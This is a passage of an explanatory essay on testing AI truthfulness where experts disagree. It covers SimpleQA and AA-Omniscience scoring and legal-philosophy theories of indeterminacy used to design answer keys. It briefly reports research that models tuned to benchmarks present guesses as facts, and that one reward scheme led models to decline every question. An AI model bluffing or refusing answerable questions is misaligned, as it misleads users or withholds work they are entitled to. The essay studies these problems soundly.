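# Measuring AI truthfulness when experts disagree about the right answer

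## What truthfulness tests measure and why they need an answer key

A truthfulness test for a language model consists of questions, an answer key, and a rule for comparing the model's replies with the key. Developers use these tests to judge whether a new model improves on the last, and buyers use them to choose between products. The method works well when all experts on a subject would write the same key, but in law and in parts of medicine and politics, they would write different ones.

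Two legal questions show the difference. The first is who wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion (the published reasons for its decision) in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on racial segregation in schools. A grader with no legal training can look up the decision, see that it was Chief Justice Earl Warren, and mark every other name wrong. The second is whether a supplier who ended a ten-year contract with three weeks' warning gave the "reasonable notice" that the law required. The grader can check that the cases in the model's reply exist and that the quotations match, and she can fail a reply that confuses contracts with crimes. But to decide whether the notice was reasonable, she has only her own judgment or a colleague's. If two experienced commercial lawyers would disagree, the "correct" answer in the key mostly reflects which of them the test's builder happened to consult.

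### Truthfulness, honesty and hallucination

A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when what it says matches what it believes, so far as it believes anything. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is honest but untruthful. It would be truthful but dishonest if it gave a correct figure that its internal workings treated as false.

Owain Evans and colleagues based a policy proposal on this distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021). They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. They chose this standard because outsiders can assess whether a system meets it without first settling what the system believed or intended.

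An answer key directly measures only truthfulness. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the labels in a dataset reflect what people know, which may differ from what a model has stored. For example, the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. But if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no stored view about the city, so a wrong answer is evidence of ignorance, not lying.

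A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, or a false claim that a source supports a statement. Definitions vary a little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, while *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) defines them as output that is inconsistent with legal facts. Both definitions assume there is a fact that someone can check the output against.

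### How two leading benchmarks choose their questions

A benchmark is a standard test given to many models under the same conditions. In a factual benchmark, each item pairs a question with a gold label, the single answer that counts as correct. The grader is usually a second language model, called the LLM judge, which compares each reply with the gold label and assigns it one of a few grades.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with 4,326 short questions. The team told question writers to ask only questions with a "single, indisputable answer". "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this rule because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so a writer had to ask which city or which company. Answers also had to stay the same over time, be supported by a web page that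 the writer could link to, and be available by the end of 2023. To keep the test hard, the team included a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong.

A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team discarded the question if the two answers differed or if the second person thought the answer disputable. It also discarded questions whose supporting evidence all came from one website. Disagreement between annotators thus counts as a defect in the question. This rule is sensible for facts like album release dates, but in law it would exclude most of the questions lawyers argue about.

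Some doubtful questions still passed this filter. A third person answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of these were grading mistakes, and 13 were mistakes by the third person. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, from which Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as with two websites that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers, such as one that asked for the year in which a Canadian exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which was on show there in both 2014 and 2015.

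SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that contradicts the answer key in any way is incorrect, even if it hedges the contradiction. One item asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and a reply that names both the scorer and a teammate is marked incorrect. This is fair for a football match, because there is a record of who scored. But under the same rule, a model that answered a disputed legal question by setting out both positions could be marked incorrect for mentioning the one missing from the key.

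The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a larger benchmark with similar rules, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six broad fields, including law. An automated system drafts the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards them. Each question must contain all the context it needs, have one short, exact answer, such as a name or a date, and be hard enough that only an expert would know it.

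In one of the published revisions, the draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Remoteness is the doctrine that limits how far a party who breaks a contract must pay for knock-on losses, and many cases address it. The revised question asks which case the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from several Commonwealth countries, decided on the subject in 2020. This removes the ambiguity, but a model can supply the case name without being able to determine whether a particular loss is too remote. A high score in the law portion is evidence that a model can recall legal names, dates and provisions, but much weaker evidence that it gives sound advice.

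### What the hallucination rates of autumn 2026 count

AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only when confident, and its judge uses four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson and colleagues derive two main figures from them:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

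The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that a model did not get right. It therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model that knows a lot can still score badly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra nevertheless ranked second among all models in accuracy. Google's models were at the low end. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

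Carbon's index was 54 and its rate was 11%. By the two formulas above, the model answered roughly 59% of all questions correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly, and it gave a partial answer or none on the remaining third or so. The 11% is therefore not the share of Carbon's answers that are false, though it is easy to misread it that way.

Comparisons over time also need care, because the questions can change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The next month, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the question set, which removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. The rise from 51% to 59% between two generations of Astra may be partly due to the new questions, so it is poor evidence that the model got worse.

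### Why marking "I don't know" as failure rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from saying "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that tuning models to such tests trains them to present guesses as facts.

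In the 2024 SimpleQA results, the choice of scoring rule changes which model ranks higher. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong and declined to answer the rest. GPT-4o leads by nine points on accuracy, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, Claude leads with about −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The Omniscience Index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

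In training experiments, the reward scheme also affected how often models abstained. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy but eliminated abstention and left hallucination rates high. A fixed scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one often led models to decline every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

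All of this concerns gaps in knowledge. The mathematics divides plausible replies into valid ones and errors, with abstention as a way to avoid the errors. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete, and the question about three weeks' notice shows one way it falls short. A lawyer who has read every relevant case knows that the cases support different answers, so "I don't know" misdescribes her position. If a test forces her to answer yes or no, the penalty formula rewards her for predicting what whoever wrote the key thought.

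### Mik's objection

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Courts apply statutes to particular disputes, and in countries such as the United States and England, their past decisions also count as law. A decision that guides or binds later courts is called a precedent. The binding part is the holding, the point of law on which the outcome rests. Later judges may be persuaded by other remarks in the opinion but do not have to follow them.

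The losing side can often appeal to a higher court, where several judges usually decide together whether the lower court applied the law correctly. A judge who disagrees with the outcome can publish a dissent. Appeal courts also disagree with one another. Most US federal appeal courts cover a region, and each binds only the lower courts in its own region, so two of them can interpret the same statute in opposite ways. Both interpretations can remain binding in their own regions for years, until the Supreme Court picks one or Congress rewrites the statute.

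Eliza Mik, who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has made the most direct case that the usual way of testing fails because of these features of law. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) starts from a contrast that Chief Justice John Roberts drew between tennis and judging. A camera can settle whether a serve was in, because "the ball either did or did not hit the line", but legal decisions often involve grey areas that require judgment.

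Mik grants that some legal questions have verifiable answers. Court records show whether a case exists, when it was decided and what the majority ruled, so a model that gets these facts wrong has hallucinated in the ordinary sense. *Large Legal Fictions* reports that the public models of early 2024 did so at least 58% of the time when asked direct, verifiable questions about federal court cases. Mik takes such results to confirm that hallucinations are easy to detect and count only when they concern verifiable facts.

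Legal advice is different because a lawyer has to select among many statutes and cases, reconcile the ones that conflict, and apply rules that can be read in several ways. Two eminent judges can start from the same law and reach opposite conclusions. Mik argues that such questions may have no "legal ground truth". Ground truth is the technical literature's term for what an answer key contains, and a hallucination is a statement that departs from it. Where there is no ground truth, calling a statement a hallucination is an opinion that depends on who is judging. A law professor, for example, will see problems in a text that a student would accept.

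The usual alternatives also fail. Automated detectors need something to compare the output with. Human lawyers' answers cannot serve as the standard, because the lawyers will disagree and someone would then have to grade their answers. If two models give different answers to an open question, the difference does not show that either is wrong. A developer who suspects an error has no agreed answer to correct it to. The abstract of a related paper, *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations*, goes further and says the paper will establish "the practical impossibility" of methods that reliably measure hallucination in this sense.

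If this is right, a published hallucination rate for open-ended legal advice reflects the graders' judgments at least as much as the model's performance. Better models would not solve this problem and, if anything, would make it worse, since a model that no longer invents cases will make most of its remaining mistakes on questions where experts disagree about what counts as a mistake. The pessimism in *Caveat Lector* about whether language models can reason or use language at all has aged badly since early 2024, but its argument about ground truth does not depend on that pessimism.

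Mik accepts that legal answers can still be evaluated. A reply that says contracts require criminal intent is plainly wrong. For answers without such clear errors, Mik suggests asking whether they are "feasible", meaning within the range of approaches the law permits, and keeping the word "hallucination" for statements that can be correct or incorrect. This helps, but someone must still decide where the range ends, and lawyers can disagree about that too. Mik also treats the absence of a single right answer as more settled than it is. In a footnote, Mik credits the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin with observing that most legal cases have no single correct answer, but Dworkin is famous for arguing against that view.

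### Five reasons why an answer may be in doubt

The objection covers less ground once one separates the reasons for doubt, because a test builder can remove some of them with a pencil.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What would remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How long does a person have to sue over a broken contract? | The place and the date |
| Ambiguous wording | Does a "biweekly" payment fall due twice a week or every two weeks? | A clearer question, or evidence of what the parties meant |
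| Vague terms | Is three weeks "reasonable notice"? | Perhaps a binding decision on very similar facts |
| Lack of evidence | Did the driver brake before a crash that nobody saw? | A recording or a witness |
| Conflicting values or interpretations | Does a statute's wording prevail when it works against the statute's purpose? | Perhaps a ruling from the highest court |

Missing context and ambiguous wording are usually faults in the question, and the editing rules of SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience deal with them well. The exception is ambiguity in the legal text itself. If the parties to a contract are suing over what "biweekly" means in it, rewording the question to remove the ambiguity would remove the issue the court has to decide.

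Replacing "reasonable notice" with "at least 30 days' notice" removes the vagueness from a question but also turns it into a different question. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* treats vague concepts and ambiguous instructions as two reasons an instruction may have no single correct response. In its experiments on synthetic data, scoring such items against one gold label gave wrong estimates of how well models performed.

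Some questions have a factual answer that nobody can establish because evidence is lacking. Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve on a particular day, for example, but websites disagree about the date. The right reply is that the sources conflict, and a test can fairly reward "I don't know." Sources also disagree when the conflict is one of interpretation, but then another archival document might not settle the question, as it would for Nixon's retirement date.

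Tests that merge these categories are hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad look inside models for a signal that marks a statement as neither true nor false. They mean it to cover contested claims, underspecified claims and claims about things absent from a model's training, but the "neither" examples they print are about invented things, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate. A model's reaction to an invented name is weak evidence about how it handles a legal question on which it has read conflicting judgments.

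One question can also have several of these problems at once. The question about the supplier names no country, so part of the doubt comes from missing context. Adding "under English law, in 2026" removes that part. Specifying what the supplier sold and how much the buyer depended on it narrows the range of plausible answers further. Some lawyers may still say yes and others no, and Mik's objection is about this remaining disagreement.

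## Whether legal questions have right answers, and the answer key each theory allows

Even after a test builder has fixed the country, the date and the facts, experienced lawyers may disagree about whether three weeks was reasonable notice. That makes the question contested. It may have a right answer that some of the lawyers have missed, or it may be indeterminate, meaning that no single answer is right and further reading would not produce one. A builder who thinks there is a right answer should try to find it and put it in the answer key, but if the builder thinks the question is indeterminate, putting a single answer in the key would be a mistake.

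Legal philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether legal questions have right answers. *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* (Capps, 2025) reports a broad consensus among legal scholars that the law sometimes "runs out" and judges must decide on other grounds. The paper tentatively rejects that consensus.

### Hart: a clear core and an uncertain fringe

The consensus owes much to H. L. A. Hart, who was professor of jurisprudence at Oxford. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word works like this. Each has a core of settled meaning, because people could not communicate through rules unless words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. Around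 the core is a penumbra, as Hart called it, of things that resemble the standard instances in some ways and differ in others, and new inventions keep adding to it.

Logic cannot decide a case in the fringe. A judge can deduce "this is forbidden" from "no vehicles" and "this is a vehicle", but the parties are arguing about whether this is a vehicle, so the judge has to choose. Hart thought that some choices were better than others. A judge might define a vehicle as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power, and then apply that definition everywhere. It would cover an electric toy car but not a bicycle. Logic does not require that definition, and a judge who adopts it without asking what the park rule is for has chosen badly.

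Some of Hart's contemporaries wanted to treat the aims that guide a judge's good choice as part of the law, so that the judge would be discovering an answer that already existed. Hart thought it simpler to admit that laws are incomplete and that judges complete them. Talk of hidden answers also makes every legal question look like a borderline case, when rules settle a great many.

One of Hart's examples was a real case, *McBoyle v. United States*. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law against taking a stolen "vehicle" across state lines did not cover an aircraft. On Hart's account, if an aircraft falls in the fringe, the Court made that answer rather than found it.

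Critics attacked both halves of this picture. Lon Fuller of Harvard asked about a military truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller was challenging the idea of a core and had no objection to the idea of a fringe. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded this one without asking about the rule's purpose. So a question can look settled by the dictionary and still divide lawyers.

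The other criticism is that disagreement about a legal question does not prove that the question lacks a right answer. David Brink, writing in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), imagines an old regulation on handling toxic substances. The officials who wrote it and today's chemists may disagree about which substances are toxic, but the answer depends on chemistry and biology, whatever either group believes. People can therefore disagree about whether a word applies even when there is a fact of the matter. Brink adds that this does not show that every hard legal question has an answer.

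A builder who followed Hart would give each question in the core a single gold label. The builder would label each question in the fringe "open" and mark wrong any reply that claimed the law already required a particular answer. Once a court with the authority to choose an answer had done so, the builder would replace "open" with that answer and add the date.

### Dworkin on two ways a question could lack an answer

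Ronald Dworkin thought that nearly every legal question in a country like the United States or Britain has a right answer. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, argues for this using an invented statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. Tom sues to enforce it, and Tim replies that it is void. The public is divided about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few legislators thought about the question when they voted, and the legislators now disagree about it too.

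Lawyers would still talk as if the contract must be either valid or not. If it is valid, the judge has a duty to enforce it, other things being equal, and if it is not, the judge has a duty to refuse. "Liable" and "guilty" work the same way. Anyone who thinks Tom's case has no right answer therefore has to explain what is wrong with the way lawyers talk. Dworkin found two such explanations and thought people tended to confuse them.

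One explanation for a legal question having no right answer is a hidden third category. "Is Tom young or old?" has no right answer if Tom is middle-aged. Perhaps a contract can likewise be neither valid nor invalid but something in between, which Dworkin calls "inchoate", and a judge may enforce it or not. The other explanation is a gap between the two answers. "Is Tom middle-aged or not?" offers no third option, but if Tom is on the border of middle age, it may be a mistake to say that he is or that he isn't.

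Let *p* be "the contract is valid". On the hidden-category view, "the contract is invalid" is a separate claim *r*, and *p* and *r* can both be false. On the gap view, "the contract is invalid" is the negation of *p*, but in some cases neither *p* nor not-*p* is true.

Dworkin accepts that a legal system could have a third category between "valid" and "not valid". A statute might say, for example, that contracts signed by people aged 16 to 20 are "inchoate". But lawyers in existing systems have no such word, and they treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid". Judges sometimes have no duty either way, as when a statute allows a sentence of anything from three to five years, but this does not mean that validity also comes in three kinds. Dworkin thinks lawyers use concepts like validity to rule out the middle option, so that a judge who has no duty to enforce a contract has a duty to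 refuse.

That leaves the gap view, and he considers three arguments for it: from vagueness, from positivism and from controversy.

### Vague words, positivism and David Copperfield

The argument from vagueness is that "sacrilegious" has no sharp boundary, so the statute can have no definite effect on contracts near the boundary. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect also depends on the principles lawyers use to interpret it, not just on its wording. Suppose one principle were that a vague statute changes the earlier law only as far as its undisputed core. A Sunday contract that is not clearly sacrilegious would then be valid, so the statute would have a definite effect despite its vague wording. Dworkin does not recommend this principle, but his point requires only that such a principle be possible.

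An objector can reply that "clearly sacrilegious" is vague as well, since if contracts were lined up from most to least sacrilegious, it would be hard to say where the clear ones ended. Dworkin answers that his opponent has divided claims into true, false and neither, so on the opponent's scheme every contract falls into one of these three groups. If a contract is in the "neither" group, it is not true that it is sacrilegious, so the principle applies and the contract is valid. In a footnote he concedes that a judge may be unable to tell which group a contract belongs to, but he counts this against the opponent's scheme. His reply works against someone who holds that scheme, but it is less help to a judge who cannot classify the contract.

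Legal positivism is the view that law exists only because of things people have done, such as issuing a command or accepting a custom. Dworkin thinks it doesn't follow that, if nobody has done anything to settle the status of Sunday contracts, neither answer can be the law. Suppose a positivist holds that a contract is valid if and only if lawmakers have done something that makes it valid. If they have done nothing, "the contract is valid" is false, so its denial is true and Tom loses. To conclude that neither answer is right, the positivist must say that a claim about validity is false only when lawmakers have ruled against it.

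To show what that would be like, he describes a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield, the hero of Dickens's novel, as though he were a real person. They may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, and deny only what contradicts it. Under these rules, it is true that David went to Salem House school, but whether he had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth has no right answer, because Dickens neither said so nor ruled it out. The players can be certain that the question has no answer because they know the whole book.

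Under more generous rules, they may assert whichever answer better explains what David says and does in the book. The question about Steerforth then probably has an answer, as does almost every other question worth asking about David, because the rules for arguing from the text have changed, though the text itself has not.

Dworkin concludes that the amount of indeterminacy in a legal system depends on which game its lawyers play, and he thinks American and British lawyers play something like the generous one. They treat an answer as right if it follows from the theory that best justifies the law everyone accepts as settled. Dworkin judges a theory first by fit, which is roughly how much of the settled law a person who held the theory would have enacted. If two theories fit equally well, the better one as a matter of political morality is the one that comes closer to the rights people really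 have.

In Tom's case, suppose the courts have always enforced wages earned on Sundays and read narrowly any statute that cancels contracts. Under one theory, the new statute covers only contracts whose content insults religion; under another, it also covers contracts signed on a holy day. The narrower theory fits more of the settled law, so Tom's contract is probably valid. If both theories fit equally well, a judge would have to ask which was fairer to people like Tom and Tim.

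Ties are still possible. No fact about David's character bears on whether he had type-A blood, so even players of the generous game should decline to say whether he did. A young legal system with few decisions might produce ties on fit in the same way, but Dworkin expects them to be so rare in a dense, modern system as to be "exotic".

### How an answer can be right when nobody can prove it

Dworkin thinks the argument from controversy is the one that has persuaded most people. On this argument, if reasonable lawyers know all the facts and still disagree, neither side can be right. It rests on what he calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim cannot be true unless someone could demonstrate it from hard facts, meaning physical facts and facts about what people do and think. To demonstrate a claim is to give arguments that anyone who understands the words must accept or else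 be irrational.

Someone who believes that hard facts are the only facts will accept the thesis. Dworkin uses the generous Copperfield game to cast doubt on it. The players argue about which story about David is more coherent, which is not a matter of hard fact. Yet they give reasons, they often agree, and when they disagree they can tell a strong argument from a weak one. Dworkin then imagines a philosopher who visits and tells them that no answer is better than any other when reasonable people disagree. If the philosopher joined in, he would soon have opinions about David and reasons for them. It would be odd for him to then step outside the game and insist that nobody's reasons, including his own, were any good.

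The philosopher might fall back on the weaker claim that the word "true" should be kept for subjects like astronomy. Dworkin would not much mind, because the players would still have reasons to prefer one answer to another and would carry on as before.

The distinction between an answer that nobody can prove and one that does not exist also applies outside law. Dworkin's example of a missing proof is whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower of London. He either did or did not, though historians may never know. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, a paper on the philosophy of vagueness, gives an example of a missing answer. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*. In the example, a translator must decide which of a foreign community's two symbols for these roots means *i*. Any true mathematical sentence about *i* remains true if −*i* replaces *i* throughout,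 so nothing could favour one translation over the other, and there is no fact that the translator has failed to discover.

Dworkin thinks Tom's case resembles the question about Richard III. The important difference is that a complete record of everything anyone did or thought would settle whether Richard was guilty but might leave lawyers still arguing about Tom.

Many judges find it hard to accept that disputed legal questions have right answers. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis*, recalls a 2002 radio discussion in which Lord Bingham, then Britain's most senior judge, called it "bizarre" to think that disputes in the highest courts had them. Guest also found opinions in which Bingham had described legal conclusions as "correct". That shows how naturally judges talk of right answers, but a judge could also call an answer "correct" if he had chosen it with care. Reading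 more opinions would not settle whether right answers exist because, as Dworkin notes, the majority and the dissent both argue that one side has the better case, so no reported decision announces a tie.

Dworkin shows that controversy alone cannot prove that a legal question has no right answer. His positive claim, that right answers almost always exist, also requires that when two theories fit the law about equally well, one is morally better. He admits that a moral sceptic will reject this, that some moral values may be impossible to rank against each other, and that he has not ruled out a good sceptical argument.

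A builder who accepted all of Dworkin's theory would put one gold label on almost every question, including the contested ones. But she could not check her labels, because each would record the conclusion of her best argument, and that conclusion could be wrong even if every expert she consulted agreed with it.

### Realists and critical legal scholars: authority for both sides

Dworkin's opponents so far agree with him that legal sources rule some answers in and others out. A more radical group doubts even this. They first argued against formalism, which Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, defines as the view that the legitimate legal reasons available to a judge justify exactly one outcome. The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s argued that this was untrue of the cases that reached appeal courts. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, later printed the accepted principles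 for reading statutes in two columns, pairing each with an opposite.

In the 1970s and 1980s a left-wing movement called critical legal studies extended the argument. According to Yablon's *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, its members rejected the idea that legal doctrine can ever compel a particular result. Solum's *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) collects the techniques they used to argue against it. Duncan Kennedy, for instance, paired rules with counter-rules. Suppose a customer agrees halfway through a building job to pay the builder more for the same work. The usual rule is that her promise is not binding, because the builder gives nothing new in return. But a judge can find that they implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price, which makes the promise binding. Legal authority supports either decision on the same facts.

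Kennedy also looked for rules that seemed precise but left the judge to decide what was fair. A court may undo a contract if both parties were mistaken about the "substance" of the deal, but not if they were mistaken about a mere "quality". Since the quality may be the whole reason for the deal, the judge can choose whichever label leads to the result she thinks fair. *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law* describes how another member of the movement, Mark Kelman, could produce arguments for both sides of a criminal case almost mechanically.

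Some claimed that even the rule that the US president must be at least 35 is indeterminate. Girardeau Spann argued that the number may stand for a principle that presidents should be mature, so a court could accept a precocious 34-year-old candidate. This extreme position still has defenders. Pi's *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* presents two theorems that together are meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the correct outcomes of any dispute. On this view, any pattern in court decisions must come from outside the law, for example from interest groups or social conditioning.

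The ordinary critical position leads to a key that lists both answers to a contested question, with the authorities supporting each. A reply would fail if it claimed that the law compelled one of them. The extreme position allows no key, because if the law never excludes an answer, no statement about what it requires can be wrong. A builder could then test only whether a model predicts what judges will do.

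### Solum, Leiter and Kress: how much the law leaves open

Solum's reply to the extreme position begins with easy cases. Someone who eats ice cream in her own home breaks no law, and one such example is enough to refute the claim that the law never decides anything. He then separates two ideas that the critics had conflated by asking how many of the orders a judge could imaginably issue in a case are consistent with the law.

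- If only one can, the law is determinate.
- If all of them can, it is indeterminate.
- If some can and others cannot, it is underdeterminate.

Even if Spann is right that a court could accept a mature presidential candidate of 34, it could not accept an immature child of 11, so the age requirement would still exclude some people. Solum notes that even in the hardest cases, a court will not award the damages to a passing stranger or declare Mickey Mouse president. He concludes that the law underdetermines results in many actual cases but not in all. How many depends partly on what one counts as a case and partly on the area of law. Surden observes in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that some legal contexts leave much less open than others.

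When the law supports two answers to a question and favours neither, most writers call the question indeterminate. Solum calls it only underdeterminate, so his vocabulary can mislead readers.

Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, thinks Solum makes too much of this distinction. He argues that if the law allows a judge to decide for either party, the loser has the same complaint whether the law left open two outcomes or every imaginable one. He also gives little weight to easy cases that nobody would take to court. For example, the fact that the opening paragraph of a law review article does not violate the antitrust laws reveals very little about how clear those laws are. Solum's distinction shows that a test builder can mark many replies to a hard question as wrong, but Leiter's objection is a reminder that the question may still have no gold label.

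Leiter also distinguishes rational from causal indeterminacy. The law is rationally indeterminate when legal reasons are not enough to justify one outcome over all others, and causally indeterminate when they are not enough to explain why the judge reached the outcome she did. By legal reasons he means the sources of law, the accepted ways of interpreting them and of describing the facts, and the reasoning that leads from rules and facts to a result.

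Predicting how judges will rule is different from knowing what the law requires. If the law lets judges either enforce a certain kind of loan or refuse, and every judge in a district used to work for a bank, a model could predict almost perfectly that they will enforce it, even though the law doesn't favor enforcing over refusing. A prejudiced judge may also ignore a result that the law does require. A benchmark that uses courts' decisions as gold labels therefore measures how well a model predicts judges, which is evidence of legal knowledge only where judges decide as they do because of the law.

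Leiter adopts two terms from Ken Kress. A question is metaphysically indeterminate if it has no right answer, and epistemologically indeterminate if nobody could be justified in saying which answer is right. For Leiter, a case is easy only if it has a right answer and people can be justified in saying what it is. Dworkin's hard cases meet only the first condition. Leiter suggests this is because counting more kinds of reasons as legal gives people more to dispute about any particular answer. Dworkin gets answers to hard questions by letting judges draw on political morality, which is also largely why those answers are so difficult to check.

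An answer key in the spirit of these moderate replies would list every answer the law permits for each question, and any other answer would count as wrong. An easy question would have one permitted answer, and a hard one might have two or three.

### Endicott on borderlines and Waldron on contested values

A builder drawing up such a list needs to know what kind of disagreement she is dealing with. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that some of it comes from vague words. A British statute of 1994 deals with night-time parties whose loud music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people nearby. Endicott imagines a million of these parties, the first deafening, the last inaudible, and each imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The statute plainly covers the first party and not the last, but no legal argument will show that it covers one particular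 party and not the next.

A court would have to draw a line somewhere and treat every organiser as either inside or outside the statute. Dworkin took this habit of lawyers and judges as a sign that there is always an answer. Endicott explains it by the courts' duty to give a verdict, which they have whether or not the law determines what the verdict should be. His explanation seems right about the million parties, but less clearly right about Tom's contract, because people who disagree about sacrilege are not trying to find a point on a scale.

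Jeremy Waldron has written about this other kind of disagreement. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for ideas, such as democracy, whose proper use people dispute because they disagree about what is valuable in them. Waldron applied the term to legal words like "cruel" and "reasonable". Two lawyers may disagree about whether three weeks was reasonable notice, and a more precise measurement would not settle the disagreement, because one is asking how long the buyer needs to find another supplier and the other is asking what the trade regards as normal.

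Vague words and contested words need different entries in an answer key. For a vague word, such as "reasonable" in "reasonable notice", the builder can set out a range, so that a reply is wrong if it calls two hours' notice reasonable or two years' notice too short. For a contested word, a range would hide what the lawyers are arguing about, so the key should set out the competing conceptions and what follows from each.

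### A usable rule: true on every admissible reading

Supervaluation, a method philosophers developed for vague language, turns these ideas into a rule a grader can apply. The builder lists the admissible readings of a legal text, which are those a competent lawyer could adopt. A claim is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and open otherwise.

Suppose lawyers could read "vehicle" in the park rule in three ways: anything with a motor that can carry people, anything on wheels that can carry people, or anything that would endanger or disturb people on foot.

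| Claim | Motor | Wheels | Danger or disturbance | Entry in the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule bans a car driven across the grass | True | True | True | True |
| The rule bans a bicycle ridden at walking pace | False | True | False | Open |
| The rule bans Fuller's truck on its pedestal | True | True | False | Open |
| The rule bans a picnic blanket | False | False | False | False |
| The rule either bans the bicycle or does not | True | True | True | True |

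The last row matters for the argument about right answers because "the rule either bans the bicycle or does not" is true on every reading, even though "the rule bans the bicycle" and "the rule does not ban the bicycle" are both open. Lawyers can therefore go on saying, as Dworkin observed they do, that Tom's contract is either valid or not valid, even if neither answer is right. Likewise, players of the strict Copperfield game may say that David either had type-A blood or did not, but they may not say which.

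The rule also catches answers that contradict themselves. A model might tell Tim that he need not pay because the contract is void, and then that he can sue Tom for breaking it. Each claim is open on its own, but the two together are false on every reading, because no reading makes the same contract both void and enforceable. A grader who scored the claims separately would miss the contradiction.

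The result depends on which readings the builder lists. Without the column for danger and disturbance, the claim about Fuller's truck would change from open to true. Mik's proposal to ask whether an answer is "feasible" had the same difficulty. Supervaluation does not remove it, but the builder has to write the readings down before grading begins, so other people can challenge them. A dictionary is not enough to compile the list, because principles of interpretation also affect what a statute does. The philosopher Silk, writing on vagueness in law, likewise distinguishes between what words conventionally mean, what determines the content of the law, and how judges ought to interpret it.

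Experts may also disagree about whether a particular reading is admissible, so the problem of the lined-up contracts applies to admissibility too. An accurate answer key would mark claims that depend on a disputed reading as unclassified and leave them out of the main score.

### Tom's contract under each theory

Suppose no court has yet ruled on Sunday contracts, and a model must say whether Tom's is valid. The theories lead to different entries in the answer key.

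| Theory | Does the question have a right answer? | Entry in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | No, if Sunday signing lies in the fringe of "sacrilegious" | "Open", until a court with authority chooses |
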